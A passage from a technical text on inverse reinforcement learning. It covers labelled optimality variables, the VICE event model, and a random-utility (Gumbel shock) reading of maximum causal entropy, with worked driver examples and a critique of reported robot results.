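The ambiguity would disappear if somebody actually labelled the steps and recorded zeros as well as ones. Suppose that 40 drivers make the same turn in the same state, and a passenger marks 30 of the turns as optimal. The log-likelihood is

30r + 10 log(1 − exp(r)),

and its maximum is at exp(r) = 30/40, so r = log 0.75 = −0.29. Fitting the reward has become a classification problem. Nothing requires the drivers to be skilled, because the information comes from the labels rather than from the choice of route. Z also drops out, since we no longer condition on every label being 1.

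These labels fix the level of the reward, since lowering it by 0.69 would reduce the predicted number of optimal turns from 30 to 15. They also rule out shaping, because each action in each state has its own frequency of optimal labels. With 40 labels, an approximate 95% interval for r runs from −0.47 to −0.11. If all 40 turns were optimal, the estimate would be zero, the same degenerate fit we get from applying this likelihood to demonstrations.

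An ordinary logistic classifier outputs log-odds, here log(30/10) = 1.10. The reward is instead the logarithm of the predicted probability.

The labels must also reflect only immediate reward, as the model assumes. A passenger who asks "was that the best turn, considering where it leads?" is judging the action's long-run value. In the two-turn example, this passenger would favour the right turn despite its lower immediate reward. Treating such judgements as immediate rewards would count the later part of the trip twice.

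We could test the model if we had both labels and demonstrations. We would estimate the probabilities (0.8, 0.5 and so on) from the labels alone, and the model would then predict that 31% of drivers turn left. If only 10% did, then either the label doesn't measure what drivers care about, or they respond to it more strongly than the model assumes. We can't run this test with demonstrations alone, because we choose the label probabilities to fit the demonstrations.

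### Events that somebody can check

The event model of Fu and colleagues, *variational inverse control with events* (VICE), replaces "optimality" with something that somebody can check, such as a block reaching its target. Besides supplying examples of success, the user chooses how often the event should happen:

- ALL: at every step, as in the labelled model.
- AT: at one specified step.
- ANY: at least once before the end.

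For ANY, the message is the probability that the event happens now, or doesn't happen now but happens later:

β_t(s, a) = p(e_t = 1 | s, a) + p(e_t = 0 | s, a) · E[β_{t+1}(s′)].

With the label probabilities from the two-turn example, the message for at least one success is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84 for the left turn and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 for the right turn. Therefore, 49.7% of drivers selected for at least one success turn left, compared with 31% of those selected for two successes.

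The message for a state has to be an average over actions here. Fu and colleagues use a sum, which is harmless for ALL in problems of fixed length, but for ANY it gives the right turn a "probability" of 1.2 and reduces left turns to 42%. Their recursion also ignores whether the event has already happened, so the agent keeps seeking it afterwards, though they note that this makes no difference before the first success.

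They first compared the queries using hand-written event probabilities. In a task where a robot arm throws a block at a target, the block's closest distance to the target averaged 0.25 with ANY and 0.36 with ALL. The gap is small relative to the variation over five trials. On a simulated running robot, the reported closest distance for ALL is 2.01, but the reported average distance is 1.33. A minimum can't exceed the average over the same steps, so that comparison is not reliable evidence.

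The experiments with learned events are stronger. Fu and colleagues supplied 1,000 successful states for a maze, 500 for a four-legged robot and 10,000 for an arm that pushes a cylinder. They compared VICE with the fixed classifier described earlier and with reinforcement learning given a signal of 1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the final distance from the goal for ANY, averaged over five trials.

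| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pushing arm | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

VICE beat the fixed classifier on all three tasks. On the two harder tasks, it also beat the true signal, which gives no guidance until the robot reaches the goal. The learned probability can rise as the robot gets closer. On the pushing task, VICE did about as well as a hand-written reward that needed the exact position of the block.

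These results show that a learned event can guide a robot, but not that its probabilities are accurate. Like demonstrations, examples of success alone don't reliably determine how high the probabilities are. For AT, halving the event's probability in every state leaves the distribution of successful states unchanged, so the examples don't show whether success in a given state is likely or rare. For ANY, the level has some effect, because a trajectory with two likely successes counts for less than twice as much as a trajectory with one, but this effect vanishes when success is rare. We can correct an event's probabilities by checking whether it occurs in a sample of states, which is impossible for a label that nobody can observe.

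### Does the optimality variable stand for anything?

Most demonstrations come without a checkable event, and for these, Tolpin's objection that the labels are fictitious has force. One reply is that the label is only notation, since the undirected form of the model makes the same predictions about behaviour without it. But if the label is only notation, "this step is optimal with probability 0.8" does not describe anything in the world, and calling Z a marginal likelihood describes only the algebra.

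Economists have a more substantial reply, which derives the same policy from the driver's private reasons instead of labels. In Rust's model, which Rawat and Rust describe, these reasons add a random shock ε(a) to the value of each action, and the driver always takes the action with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a). The shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)), apart from a shift that doesn't affect choices. The probability that action a comes out on top is then

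∫ exp(Q_a − x) · exp(−exp(−x) Σ_b exp(Q_b)) dx = exp(Q_a) / Σ_b exp(Q_b).

If the shocks have mean zero, the expected value of the best action is log Σ_a exp(Q_a). The driver can't foresee shocks or chance events, so the value of an action is its reward plus the ordinary expectation of this quantity at the next state. These are the equations of the causal model, with sums over actions.

Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) that the agreement extends to fitting. Rust's method maximises the likelihood of the observed actions, solving the control problem again for each candidate reward. When the reward is linear in features, the gradient of this likelihood is the demonstrator's average features minus the model's, exactly as in maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Economists' faster methods can be described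 in the same way, except that they replace the optimal soft value with one computed from an estimate of the demonstrator's policy, which avoids solving the control problem at every step.

This account is also more plausible as psychology. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their own policy, but it is easy to believe that people have reasons we can't see. (They also mention a theory in which entropy measures the effort of learning about the options, but it covers only a single choice.) However, unseen reasons lead to the formula only if the shocks have a Gumbel distribution and are independent from one step to the next. Independence is false for some private reasons, since a driver who is late at the first junction is still late at the second.

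Under the random-utility reading, a reward measures how much a step matters relative to the variation in the driver's private reasons, which the model represents as random shocks. For the driver with θ = 1.06, a toll lowers a route's utility by 1.06 units, or about 0.8 times the shocks' standard deviation of 1.28. If the driver's private reasons became half as variable, the fitted θ would double even though the driver's dislike of tolls had not changed. exp(−1.06) = 0.35 is the odds of taking a one-toll route rather than a free one, not the frequency of any event.

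Random utility supports only the causal model. A driver with private reasons still finds the drawbridge raised half the time, and nothing in random utility corresponds to conditioning the bridge's position on success. The exact posterior model needs actual selection, such as a researcher who discards recordings of failed attempts. The label then means that the researcher kept the recording, and we could estimate its probability by counting the discarded ones.
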